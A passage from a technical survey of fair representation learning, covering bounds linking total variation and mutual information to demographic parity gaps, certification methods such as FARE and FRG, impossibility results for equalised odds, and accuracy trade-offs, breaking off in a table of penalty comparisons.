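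8. Collect a second sample from another source. Apply the existing attacker to it, to see whether the pattern carries over, and then train a new attacker on part of it, to see whether the vectors reveal S there in some other way.
9. Give the attacker everything that a real recipient would have. This includes Y if the vectors come with labels, and repeated encodings of the same input if the encoder adds noise and people can query it more than once.

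## What independence guarantees about later decisions

An attacker can show that Z contains information about S, but an organisation that releases vectors also needs to know how unfair decisions made from them could be. If Z were exactly independent of S, decisions made from Z would have no demographic parity gap. Trained encoders only come close to independence, so the organisation needs a result that bounds the gap in terms of the small dependence that remains.

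### The largest possible parity gap

The total variation distance (TV) between the groups' distributions of Z is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one region of the vector space:

TV = max over regions A of |P(Z in A | S = 0) − P(Z in A | S = 1)|

A yes-or-no classifier that uses only Z accepts the vectors in some region A. Its parity gap is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in A, so it can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the groups' distributions of Z.

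The limit also holds for classifiers that decide partly at random. If a classifier accepts vector z with probability g(z), and the two groups have densities p0 and p1, then the difference between their acceptance rates is the integral of g(z) · (p0(z) − p1(z)). This is largest when g is 1 wherever p0 exceeds p1 and 0 everywhere else. That yes-or-no rule has a gap of exactly TV, so no smaller limit would hold for every classifier.

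For example, suppose Z takes only three values.

| Value of Z | Younger writers | Older writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% |

The total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z is 0.3. A classifier that accepts only Z = 1 has a gap of 0.3 between the groups' acceptance rates, while one that accepts both Z = 1 and Z = 3 accepts 70% of each group and has no gap. The distance is the largest gap that any classifier using only Z can produce, and a classifier trained for an ordinary task may have a much smaller one.

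The same region gives the best attack. The score that Madras and colleagues use for an adversary equals twice its balanced accuracy minus 1, and the highest possible score is TV. This gives the equation that Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, use to interpret the distance:

best possible balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

The highest balanced accuracy an attacker can reach is (1 + TV)/2, which is 65% in the example. A balanced accuracy of 56% therefore means that TV is at least 0.12 and that some decision could have a parity gap of at least 12 percentage points, as the attacker's own guesses do. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker reached 56.0% for race on the sentiment task, with groups of equal size, and their 63.1% on the mention task implies a possible gap of at least 26 points.

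### The mutual information version

Gupta and colleagues prove that low mutual information between Z and S also limits the parity gap of every classifier. For two groups of equal size, the proof is short. Let P0 and P1 be the groups' distributions of Z, and let M be the distribution for everyone, which lies halfway between them. The mutual information is the average KL divergence from the groups to M:

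I(Z;S) = ½ · KL(P0 ‖ M) + ½ · KL(P1 ‖ M)

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the KL divergence between two distributions is at least twice their squared total variation distance. Each group is at a distance of TV/2 from M, so:

I(Z;S) ≥ 2 · (TV/2)² = TV²/2

gap ≤ TV ≤ √(2 · I(Z;S))

A mutual information of 0.01 nats limits the gap to about 0.14. The limit grows with the square root of the mutual information, so halving it requires cutting the information to a quarter. Above 0.5 nats, the limit exceeds 1 and excludes nothing.

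Some representations come very close to this limit. If Z is one bit that matches the writer's age group 57% of the time, I is 0.0098 nats and the gap can be 0.14. Other representations with about the same I allow only a much smaller gap. If Z identifies the age group of 1.4% of writers with certainty and reveals nothing about the rest, I is also about 0.01 nats, but no decision based on Z can have a gap above 0.014.

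When a share p of people has S = 1, the same steps give gap ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p))). If p is 5% and I is 0.01 nats, the gap can be as large as 0.32. For more than two groups, Gupta and colleagues' theorem implies a limit of √(2I) divided by the share of the smallest group. If that share is 5%, the limit at 0.01 nats is 2.8, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

(Their printed bound for two groups is looser than the one above by a factor of about two. One step uses the integral of |p0 − p1| as the limit on the gap, and this integral is twice the total variation distance.)

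### Why a small MMD gives no such limit

The MMD compares the groups' averages only for functions of Z that are smooth in the kernel's sense, which Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, define as functions whose norm is at most 1. The norm ‖f‖ is larger for functions that change quickly relative to the kernel width. For any function f with a finite norm:

difference in the groups' averages of f ≤ ‖f‖ · MMD

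A threshold jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. Functions with a finite norm under a Gaussian kernel are all continuous, so this inequality doesn't cover thresholds.

Suppose Z is 0 for every younger writer and 0.001 for every older one, and the kernel width is 1. The MMD is only 0.001, but a threshold at 0.0005 gives a parity gap of 1. The inequality also allows a smooth score that differs by 1 between the two values, but its norm would have to be at least 1,000.

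Normalising Z would expose this difference, but not every difference of this kind. Suppose younger writers' values are spread evenly over 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.998, and older writers' over 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.999. The MMD is at most 0.001 before normalisation and 0.004 after it. A rule that accepts a value if its third decimal is even still accepts every younger writer and no older one. The Wasserstein distance is also 0.001 in both examples before normalisation, because it limits the gap between groups only for scores that change at a bounded rate. FairSplit's bound is similarly restricted to the mean logits of linear classifiers.

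A large MMD proves that unfair decisions are possible, because TV is at least half the MMD. But when the MMD is small and positive, no function of it gives a limit on unfairness that holds for every classifier. Checking a finite list of smooth scores does not help either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the two distributions differ, some smooth score has different averages in the two groups, even when every score on the list has equal averages.

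### From estimates to guarantees with stated confidence

The total variation distance between the two groups' encoder outputs directly limits the gap between their decision rates. But like mutual information, it can't be estimated reliably by counting how often each vector appears in a batch. Nearly every vector is unique, so the estimated distance is close to 1 whatever the encoder does.

#### FARE: encoders with few possible outputs

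Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid this problem by using an encoder with only k possible outputs. Their encoder is a decision tree that gives everyone in the same leaf the same vector. It chooses splits by minimising:

(1 − γ) · G_Y + γ · (0.5 − G_S)

G is the Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of people in a leaf with Y = 1 in the first term and S = 1 in the second. The first term favours leaves in which most people have the same label, and the second favours leaves that mix the groups evenly.

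Since many people share each vector, a program can count how many of them belong to each group. If the groups are equal in size, the best attacker guesses the majority in each leaf, so its balanced accuracy is the average majority share, weighted by the size of the leaf. (For unequal groups, the formula first divides each group's share of the leaf by twice its share of the population.) FARE computes an upper confidence limit on this accuracy in three steps:

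1. It uses the training data to limit the error in the overall group sizes, which don't depend on the encoder.
2. It uses validation data to compute an upper limit for each group's share of every leaf.
3. It uses test data to estimate how common each leaf is, with an allowance for sampling error.

If the resulting limit is B, the certificate is 2B − 1. With 95% confidence, no classifier trained on the vectors has a parity gap larger than this value.

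The allowances can be large. Suppose each of ten leaves contains 1,000 people from the validation data, and one group makes up 60% of every leaf. The estimated limit on the gap is 0.20. If the second step is allowed a 4% chance of failing, the upper limit on each majority share is about 64.4%, which raises the certificate to 0.29. With 10,000 people per leaf, it would be about 0.23. The certificates were indeed tighter on census data for the whole United States than on the smaller California dataset.

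The certificate assumes that the samples are independent and come from the population in which the vectors will be used. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions or the type of classifier. On Heritage Health, with age as the sensitive attribute, one classifier had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certificate.

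Certificates can be much looser on new tasks. For five medical conditions that the encoders had not been trained to predict, Jovanović and colleagues selected classifiers with measured gaps of at most 5 points, but the certificates for the representations ranged from 12 to 57 points.

The procedure works for any encoder with finitely many outputs. For example, the organisation could group a neural encoder's vectors into clusters and release only the cluster each vector belongs to. Jovanović and colleagues tried simple clustering of the input data, which gave valid certificates but much less fairness than the tree.

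#### FRG: choosing the limit in advance

FARE computes a certificate for a finished encoder. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the permitted gap ε and the probability of failure δ beforehand. Their method, FRG, also allows continuous vectors. It has four steps:

1. Split the training data into a large part and a small part, 90% and 10% in the experiments.
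2. On the large part, train an encoder that keeps as much information about the input as possible while an estimated upper limit on the gap stays below ε.
3. Train a separate adversary to predict S from the finished encoder's vectors, again on the large part.
4. Run the adversary on the small part and compute a confidence interval for the gap in its guesses. If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, return the encoder. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

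Suppose the small part has 1,000 writers from each age group, and the adversary predicts "younger" for 52% of the younger writers and 48% of the older ones. The measured gap is 4 points. With δ = 0.1, a t-test gives a margin of 3.7 points, so the upper limit is 7.7. The encoder passes if ε is 8 points and fails if it is 4. After a failure, FRG does not test another encoder on the same data, because with enough attempts an unfair one would pass by chance.

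FRG guarantees at most a δ probability of returning an encoder that breaks the limit. This probability covers all runs, including those that find no solution, so δ = 0.1 doesn't give 90% confidence in each returned encoder. If FRG found a solution in only 20% of runs, half of the returned encoders could be unfair without violating the guarantee.

Luo and colleagues assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, that the average in the t-test is approximately normal, and that the adversary is the best possible one. The first two assumptions are reasonable for a large, stable dataset. The third is much more doubtful, because attackers often recover what an adversary missed, and an adversary that guesses the larger group for everyone shows no gap at all. The stated confidence covers sampling error but not the risk of a weak adversary. FARE's certificate avoids that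 risk by using counts instead of an adversary.

The experiments used gender as the sensitive attribute on Adult and Heritage Health, and marital status in five groups on Californian census data. For each setting, Luo and colleagues trained 20 encoders with δ = 0.1. FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs and kept the gap within ε in at least 90%, including when a classifier tried to predict S. Several rival methods met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data. Twenty runs can only roughly test whether the failure rate is at most 10%, because a method with a true failure rate of 14% could still complete all 20 without failing.

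FARE also kept the gap within ε with high probability, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε. FRG's advantage therefore depends on a stronger assumption.

A strict guarantee can leave a representation with little predictive value. On Adult, with ε = 3.5 points and δ = 0.01, FRG never found a solution when it trained the encoder with a small safety margin. With a larger margin it did, but a classifier ranked a random positive above a random negative at most 59% of the time, and with the largest margins 50% of the time, which is chance.

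#### Replacing the adversary with a bound

Luo and colleagues also tried to remove the assumption about the adversary by limiting the mutual information I(Z;S) instead. To guarantee a gap of at most 20 points on Adult using Gupta and colleagues' theorem, they had to keep it below 0.0044 nats. The resulting encoders had almost no gap but gave poor predictions. The sharper inequality above would allow 0.018 nats, four times as much, but this would probably not have improved the predictions enough, because the upper bound they computed on I(Z;S) also includes information about the input that is unrelated to S.

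One of Gupta and colleagues' own encoders shows how loose the theorem is. It had a mutual information of about 0.035 nats and a measured gap of about 15 points. The printed theorem would have allowed a gap of about 56 points, and the sharper version 28.

The parity gap can't exceed the total variation, although Luo and colleagues reject total variation as an alternative on the grounds that no known function links the two. The real obstacle to using it is estimating it for continuous vectors.

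### Equal acceptance rates, unequal errors

All of these limits apply to demographic parity. The first section showed that independence doesn't guarantee equalised odds, and the failure can be total. Let Z be a fair coin that is independent of age. Among younger writers the label Y equals Z, and among older writers it equals 1 − Z. A classifier that predicts Ŷ = Z gives:

| | Younger writers | Older writers |
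|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 100% |

The parity gap is 0, but the classifier classifies every younger writer correctly and every older writer incorrectly. This pattern fits the earlier example, in which younger writers mention people only in conversational tweets and older writers mention people only in other tweets.

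Although Z reveals nothing about age by itself, it reveals age completely to anyone who also knows Y.

The classifier in this example is right only half the time overall. Shen and colleagues show that such failures are limited for tasks that Z predicts well. In the extreme case, Z determines Y and is independent of S. Both groups then have the same distribution of Z, and each vector has the same label in both groups. The distribution of Z within each label is therefore also the same, so every classifier satisfies equalised odds. This case is possible only if the base rates are equal. When independence and predictability are only approximate, they prove limits that grow linearly with the departure from each. An organisation can therefore say something about an unknown task only if its vectors turn out to predict that task well.

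Independence also protects decisions only if they use Z alone. Suppose a vendor adds another bit that equals Z for younger writers and 1 − Z for older ones. Neither bit reveals age by itself, but comparing them always does. For equalised odds, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding result in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, showing that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair yet allow the greatest possible unfairness when combined.

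### Penalising dependence within each label

CLINIC aims to reduce the conditional mutual information, which averages the dependence between Z and S within each label:

I(Z;S|Y) = P(Y = 1) · I(Z;S|Y = 1) + P(Y = 0) · I(Z;S|Y = 0)

If it is zero, Z is independent of S within each label, so every classifier that uses only Z satisfies equalised odds. In the coin example the conditional information is 0.69 nats, the maximum, while I(Z;S) is zero. The chain rule of mutual information shows where the difference comes from:

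I(Z;S|Y) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) − I(Z;Y)

The conditional penalty is larger than the ordinary one when Z predicts the label better if the writer's age is known. In the example, Z predicts the label perfectly when combined with the age but is useless without it.

The earlier limits also apply within each label. If the groups are equally common among positives, the gap in true positive rates is at most √(2 · I(Z;S|Y = 1)). Because I(Z;S|Y) is an average over labels, it can be small even when the value for a rare label is larger. When I(Z;S|Y) is 0.01 and half the tweets are positive, I(Z;S|Y = 1) could be as high as 0.02, which allows a gap of 0.20. If only 10% are positive, it could be as high as 0.1, which allows a gap of 0.45.

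To seek independence within each label, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses two adversaries, one for tweets with Y = 1 and one for those with Y = 0. Each weights the two groups equally, as the adversary of Madras and colleagues does.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfect alignment within labels keeps the parity gap from exceeding the difference in base rates. With base rates b0 and b1, the formula for acceptance rates in the first section gives:

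gap = |TPR − FPR| · |b0 − b1| ≤ |b0 − b1|

If the base rates differ, using both penalties at full strength leaves Z with no information about Y. The same equation holds for any region of the vector space, with TPR and FPR replaced by the region's probabilities among positives and negatives. When the base rates differ, the gap can be zero for every region only if those two probabilities are always equal. Matsui Smola and Smola prove this conflict with kernels. The organisation has to choose which criterion matters or accept a compromise between them.

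FARE and FRG can both certify equalised odds by running their procedures separately on people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, allowing each run half the permitted failure probability. In Jovanović and colleagues' tests on Heritage Health, these certificates became much looser at high accuracy. They also require the labels, so an organisation can't issue them for tasks it doesn't know about.

### Other populations and other tasks

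Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can be fair for every task. Part of their proof shows how demographic parity can fail in a new population. Any classifier that uses Z and accepts some people but not others must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population made up equally of people like these two, the groups' acceptance rates differ by 1. The encoder hasn't changed, but its outputs, which were independent of S in the old population, now determine S.

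This is a worst case, and milder changes do less damage. If the distribution of Z shifts by a total variation distance of at most η within each group, the largest possible gap rises by at most 2η. A shift of 0.05 in each group could raise it from 0.12 to 0.22. A change in the relative size of the groups has no effect by itself, because the gap compares acceptance rates within groups. Lechner and colleagues overlook this when they contrast a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other. The difference in proportions matters only if the branch's applicants also differ from other members of their own group, which they may well do.

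A representation can guarantee demographic parity if its designer knows the population and the population stays the same. These conditions aren't enough to guarantee equalised odds. For any decision that accepts some people and rejects others in each group, one can define a task whose label equals the decision in one group and its opposite in the other. The decision is then always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, which violates equalised odds.

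Such a task is contrived, but ordinary pairs of tasks conflict as well. Suppose the platform wants to predict both mentions (Y₁) and positive sentiment (Y₂), and Z allows perfect predictions of both. A vendor could then use the prediction of Y₁ as the decision for Y₂. This satisfies equalised odds only if the two groups have the same share of tweets with Y₁ = 1 among their positive tweets, and likewise among their negative tweets. Swapping the tasks gives two more conditions. Under all four conditions, every combination of the two labels is equally common in both groups, so each task has equal base rates. If either task has unequal base rates, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and guarantee equalised odds for both.

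(Lechner and colleagues state this for any two different tasks, but there is an exception when one label is always the opposite of the other. A representation that stores only the first label then serves both tasks perfectly and satisfies equalised odds.)

The theorem rules out a general promise of equalised odds, but because it requires perfect accuracy, it doesn't exclude useful compromises between a few known tasks. A data owner can promise demographic parity to vendors whose tasks are unknown, as long as the vendors use only Z and the population stays the same. To promise equalised odds, the owner needs to know the task and have its labels.

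## The cost in accuracy

If two groups have different base rates, even a perfect classifier accepts them at different rates. Demographic parity therefore rules out perfect accuracy, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove how many errors it forces. With base rates b0 and b1, any classifier that satisfies exact parity has:

error0 + error1 ≥ |b0 − b1|

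The proof starts with a single group. Suppose 30% of its members are positive and the classifier accepts 20%. Then at least 10% of the group are positives that the classifier rejected. In general, if a group has base rate b and acceptance rate r, its share of false positives minus its share of false negatives is r − b. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |b − r|. Parity gives both groups the same r, so their error rates add up to at least |b0 − r| + |b1 − r|, which is at least |b0 − b1| by the triangle inequality.

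With base rates of 30% and 10%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The table shows the smallest possible error rates when the input determines the label exactly.

| Accepted in each group | Error, group with base rate 30% | Error, group with base rate 10% | Overall error if the second group is 5% of people |
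|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 19% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 1% |

The sum is 20 points in every row, but the overall error ranges from 19% to 1%. A developer who minimises overall error would choose the last row, which puts every mistake on the smaller group. Overall accuracy can therefore hide the errors that parity causes, so an evaluation should report each group's error rate.

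A parity gap in the classifier's predictions lowers the minimum sum of the groups' error rates by the size of the gap. For any classifier that uses only the encoder's output Z, the gap is at most the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z. If that distance is 0.05, the minimum falls from 20 percentage points to no less than 15.

The theorem gives a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, not the amount by which that sum exceeds an ordinary classifier's. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, where the base rates of men and women differ by 19.7 points, an ordinary network had a parity gap of 18.9 points, and its error rates for men and women added up to 27.5 points. Training with an adversary at a penalty weight of 5 cut the gap to 3.2 points. This raised the theoretical minimum from 0.8 to 16.5 points, but the actual sum rose by only 2 points, to 29.5.

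In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show that the limit is tight. Starting from the best unconstrained classifier, they construct a randomised one that satisfies parity and is as accurate as parity allows. For more than two groups, the limit has no simple formula, but a linear programme can compute it.

### Does independence equalise the error rates?

Zhao and Gordon also prove a positive result about the *difference* between the groups' error rates. Applied to a representation, it is:

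|error0 − error1| ≤ noise0 + noise1 + TV + D

The noise terms are the lowest error rates any classifier using Z could reach in each group. TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, and D is how often the groups' best classifiers disagree. An encoder that makes Z independent of S reduces TV to zero. If Z also predicts the label well and the same classifier is best for both groups, the groups' error rates must be close.

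This helps only when the base rates are also close, because the right-hand side is never smaller than |b0 − b1|. Group 0's best classifier accepts a share of that group within noise0 of b0. Switching to group 1's best classifier changes the share by at most D, and applying that classifier to group 1 instead changes it by at most TV. The resulting share is within noise1 of b1. The sum of noise0, D, TV and noise1 is therefore at least |b0 − b1|.

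For Adult, the theorem therefore can't guarantee a difference below 19.7 points, while the ordinary network's error rates differed by only 11.5. The adversary reduced the difference to 10.6 points at weights of 1 and 5, but only to 11.2 at a weight of 50. Zhao and Gordon describe the difference as gradually decreasing, which doesn't fit the result at 50.

### Parity and equalised odds together

Parity alone can leave much of the predictive signal intact. In the middle row of the table, the classifier accepts 67% of the positives and none of the negatives in one group, and all of the positives and 11% of the negatives in the other, which violates equalised odds. If the base rates differ, making Z independent of S both overall and within each label removes all signal about the label (see the previous section). Matsui Smola and Smola proved this in May 2026 with an equation that also covers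 approximate independence.

Take any region of the vector space. Let δ be the difference between the groups' probabilities of falling in it, δ₊ the same difference among positives, and δ₋ the same difference among negatives. Let ω be the difference between positives and negatives within group 1. Then:

δ = b0 · δ₊ + (1 − b0) · δ₋ + (b0 − b1) · ω

If δ, δ₊ and δ₋ are all zero and the base rates differ, ω must be zero too.

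The same equation shows how much signal returns when some unfairness is allowed. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the parity gap and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In each group:

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |b0 − b1|

When the two groups have base rates of 30% and 10%, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most five times the permitted unfairness, ε + ρ. If ε + ρ can be no more than 10 percentage points, the difference between the two rates is at most 50 points.

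Some decisions lie exactly on this line. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds, so ρ is zero. Its signal is 70 points, and it accepts 31% of one group and 17% of the other, a parity gap of 14 points. Giving a random half of the people the same fixed answer halves the signal to 35 points and the gap to 7.

The straight line ends at the most informative decision that satisfies equalised odds exactly. Beyond that point, more signal requires unequal error rates, and the frontier depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola computed this part of the frontier for Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data, with ten random splits of each. In all 30 cases, giving up exact equalised odds added signal only for the group that was easier to predict.

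Most classifiers trained on the outputs of adversarial, variational and prototype encoders fell well below the computed frontier. Part of that shortfall may come from an unequal comparison, since the frontier uses a separate threshold for each group and so needs the sensitive attribute S at decision time.

Matsui Smola and Smola write that their theorem "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". That overstates the result, because most penalties target only one of the two criteria.

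### The frontier for equalised odds alone

A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds whatever the base rates, so enforcing this criterion reduces accuracy only when the label is hard to predict. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) measures a prediction's usefulness by I(Ŷ;Y) and its violation of equalised odds by I(Ŷ;S|Y). The frontier is the highest usefulness possible at each level of violation.

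Xu proves that this frontier is concave if randomisation is allowed. Suppose one predictor has a usefulness of 0.30 nats and a violation of 0.04, and another has a usefulness of 0.20 nats and no violation. Using each for a random half of the people gives a usefulness of 0.25 nats and a violation of 0.02, if the record shows which predictor made each decision. Varying the split gives every point on the straight line between the two predictors, so each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before.

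Removing the last of the fairness violation can reduce accuracy especially sharply. On the Bank dataset, Xu found that usefulness stayed high until the violation was close to zero and then fell steeply, so allowing a very small violation recovered nearly all of the loss. These results concern predictions, and a representation that has to be fair for every classifier loses at least as much accuracy.

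A second theorem shows that the trade-off is unavoidable if X is independent of S given the label and every label can occur in every group. Under these conditions, a predictor that satisfies equalised odds can be no more useful than the best one that ignores S.

The tweets from the first section, with base rates of 60% and 30%, show why. Suppose a tweet's wording is equally common in tweets with and without a mention. A classifier that is given the author's age is most accurate if it predicts "yes" for younger writers and "no" for older ones. If half of these ambiguous tweets come from each group, it classifies 65% of them correctly. A classifier without the age is most accurate if it always predicts "no", which is correct for 55% of them. Using age improves accuracy but gives younger writers more false positives.

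Xu acknowledges that the first assumption may not hold for raw data. When it does hold, any encoder that receives only X already satisfies equalised odds, so the theorem describes the accuracy lost by withholding S rather than by adding a penalty. In real tweets, the wording reveals age even among tweets with the same label, and the theorem does not quantify the accuracy lost by removing that information.

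### Why removing S can't help on similar data

Some researchers use fair representations hoping to raise accuracy, especially in medical imaging, where equal but worse diagnoses help nobody. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that this cannot work when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The full proof is in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

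One analysis divides the input into features caused by a medical condition, such as a skin lesion, and features caused by the sensitive attribute, such as pigmentation. In this analysis, a dataset is unbiased if pigmentation doesn't help predict the diagnosis once the lesion is known. A fair encoder must then be effective, meaning that it removes information about the sensitive attribute that an ordinary encoder would have kept, and harmless, meaning that it keeps everything in the test inputs that helps predict the label.

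The argument assumes that a well-trained ordinary encoder keeps only information that helps with its task. If it keeps pigmentation, pigmentation must help to predict the label in the training data, so those data are biased. A fair encoder can use only the lesion. If it is no less accurate than the ordinary encoder on the test data, pigmentation must not help there, so the test data are unbiased. The two datasets therefore can't have the same distribution.

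In practice, ordinary encoders probably don't keep only the information that helps with their task. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder kept information about age even when trained on balanced data, where age by itself didn't help with the task. Removing such information could leave accuracy unchanged.

A fair encoder can sometimes use both kinds of feature. Suppose the two age groups mention people equally often, but younger writers score one point higher on conversational style than older writers with the same tendency to mention someone. If slang identifies the younger writers, an encoder can subtract a point from the score whenever it detects slang. Its output can then be independent of age and keep all the information about mentions.

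These objections weaken the claim that removing S must do harm, but not the main conclusion, since an ordinary encoder could learn the same correction. Adding a restriction can't raise the best accuracy available on the same distribution when data is unlimited, though a penalty might still help with limited data by reducing overfitting.

Jones and colleagues looked for such a benefit in a study of 660 training runs on X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. When the training and test images came from the same distribution, adversarial training lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups, in all eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Accuracy fell most where S was hardest to predict from the image. Jones and colleagues suggest that the features revealing S are then more entangled with those needed for the diagnosis.

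### When measured accuracy is the wrong yardstick

The futility argument applies only if the test data are a fair standard. A random split leaves the same bias in the training and test sets, so, as Jones and colleagues point out, a model may achieve higher test accuracy by reproducing that bias.

A hypothetical set of hiring records covers 100 people in each of two groups. Thirty people in each group are qualified, but past managers recorded 20 of the 30 in the second group as unqualified.

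| | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified | Accepted by a classifier that finds the truly qualified | Its measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Second group | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20% |

The recorded base rates are 30% and 10%, so Zhao and Gordon's theorem requires measured errors of at least 20 points under parity. This classifier's measured errors are exactly 20 points, but it makes no real mistakes. A classifier that copies the records has a measured accuracy of 100% and satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, but it rejects 20 qualified people. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also distinguishes equalised odds, which needs reliable labels, from demographic parity, which needs no labels.

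Test accuracy can also mislead if the model is later used under different conditions. If a hospital's scanner made one group's images darker, a network might learn to combine darkness with signs of disease. That pattern would raise test accuracy but fail once the hospital replaced the scanner.

These examples show that a fair representation could be more accurate where it matters, but not that a penalty will produce one. Jones and colleagues tested this by biasing one group's training data and keeping the test data clean. They altered the group's images, dropped examples to change its base rate, or corrupted its labels. Adversarial training raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the images were altered and S was easy to predict from them. It brought little benefit for changed base rates or corrupted labels, and it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups where S was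 hard to predict.

Another experiment by Jones and Glocker makes the result for wrong labels somewhat surprising. They mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative and trained ordinary networks on the result. Accuracy fell significantly only on datasets where the image strongly revealed the group. On the other datasets, the networks apparently couldn't learn a separate rule for the mislabelled group and applied the correct pattern from the other group to everyone. Hiding the group should in principle have the same effect, but the adversary didn't reliably produce it.

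The disagreement therefore depends on assumptions about the data. The measured loss in accuracy is a real loss only if the labels are correct, the model will be used on similar people, and decisions may legitimately reflect any difference in base rates. Dismissing the loss means assuming that the labels or the sample created the difference, and that the penalty removes this false difference without removing real ones. For example, if a disease really is more common in one group, diagnosing all groups at the same rate means missed cases or false alarms.

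The dataset alone can't show which assumptions are right. Opposing causal accounts can fit the same data, so every method needs causal and ethical assumptions from outside the data. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. A clean test set would help, but an organisation with enough clean data could train on it instead.

### Separating avoidable from unavoidable cost

The theorems give limits for the best possible encoder. A real encoder may lose more accuracy because the penalty measures dependence poorly or because training ends at a bad solution. Designers of fair systems therefore need to know the best predictor under a given constraint as well as the trade-off, as Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) argue in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Transports to Wasserstein-Barycenter*.

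Some of the accuracy lost in Zhao and Gordon's experiments on Adult was probably avoidable. Raising the adversary's weight from 5 to 50 increased the overall error from 16.6% to 20.1% but reduced the parity gap by only 0.4 points, from 3.2 to 2.8. The heavier penalty may have removed information about gender that the classifier wasn't using, but almost all of the extra error did not make this classifier's decisions any fairer by that measure.

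Sadeghi and colleagues estimate the frontier itself, without gradient descent. Each coordinate of their encoder is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. They choose the weights to maximise:

(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, S)

Dep is the simplified version of HSIC described earlier. The coordinates of Z must be nearly uncorrelated and have a variance close to 1, which prevents the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking Z. The problem then reduces to finding eigenvalues, a standard matrix calculation that gives the global optimum and the best number of coordinates for each λ. Repeating it for 70 values of λ traces a curve of accuracy against unfairness.

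Sadeghi and colleagues compared encoders trained in other ways with this curve at the same level of unfairness. They did this on census data from Washington and New York, with employment as the label and age as the sensitive attribute, and on CelebA. Adversarial encoders and a network trained with full HSIC both fell below the curve, and the adversarial encoders' results on the census data varied widely between runs. Full HSIC can detect every kind of dependence, so Sadeghi and colleagues attribute that network's shortfall to training, which isn't guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

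The adversaries had a different problem on synthetic data, where the distribution of some coordinates of S changed with the input but their mean stayed constant. An adversary trained with squared error couldn't detect this dependence, so no penalty weight made the vectors independent of S. Better optimisation wouldn't have helped, because the penalty didn't measure the dependence.

An encoder below the estimated curve loses more accuracy than it has to, because another encoder has done better. An encoder on the curve may also lose more than it has to, because the estimate covers only kernel encoders and one measure of dependence, and for CelebA it starts from the features of a network already trained on the main task. Sadeghi and colleagues also suggest that their weighted objective may miss some points on the frontier, as fixed penalty weights can.

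Combining the estimated curve with Zhao and Gordon's theorem divides a loss in accuracy into avoidable, unavoidable and undetermined parts. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 30% and 10%. An ordinary encoder gives 92% accuracy, and a penalised one gives 84% with a parity gap of 2 points. If the estimated curve reaches 89% at that gap, at least 5 of the 8 points lost are avoidable. The theorem implies that the two groups' error rates add up to at least 18 points, so no classifier with that gap can be more than 91% accurate, and at least 1 point is unavoidable. The other 2 points could be either, and only a better encoder or a tighter theoretical limit would settle the question.

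## How the penalties compare in experiments

In a 2022 paper that set the pattern for single-loop training on text, Colombo and colleagues compared an adversary, their own earlier mutual information estimator and five fixed formulas under the same conditions. The main tasks were predicting sentiment and mentions on DIAL, with race as the sensitive attribute, and predicting mentions on PAN16, with age or gender. They trained every method with the same five penalty weights, from 0.001 to 10, using both the recurrent encoder and BERT. They then tested each frozen encoder with a new attacker that had three hidden layers.

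Each cell below gives the accuracy on the main task, then the attacker's accuracy, both in per cent. Chance is 50% for both.

| Penalty, with BERT | DIAL sentiment, race | DIAL mentions, race | PAN16 mentions, age | PAN16 mentions, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 / 76.7 | 81.7 / 79.1 | 87.0 / 65.0 | 87.0 / 65.0 |
| Adversary | 74.9 / 72.3 | 82.2 / 75.3 | 87.0 / 60.0 | 87.3 / 61.3 |
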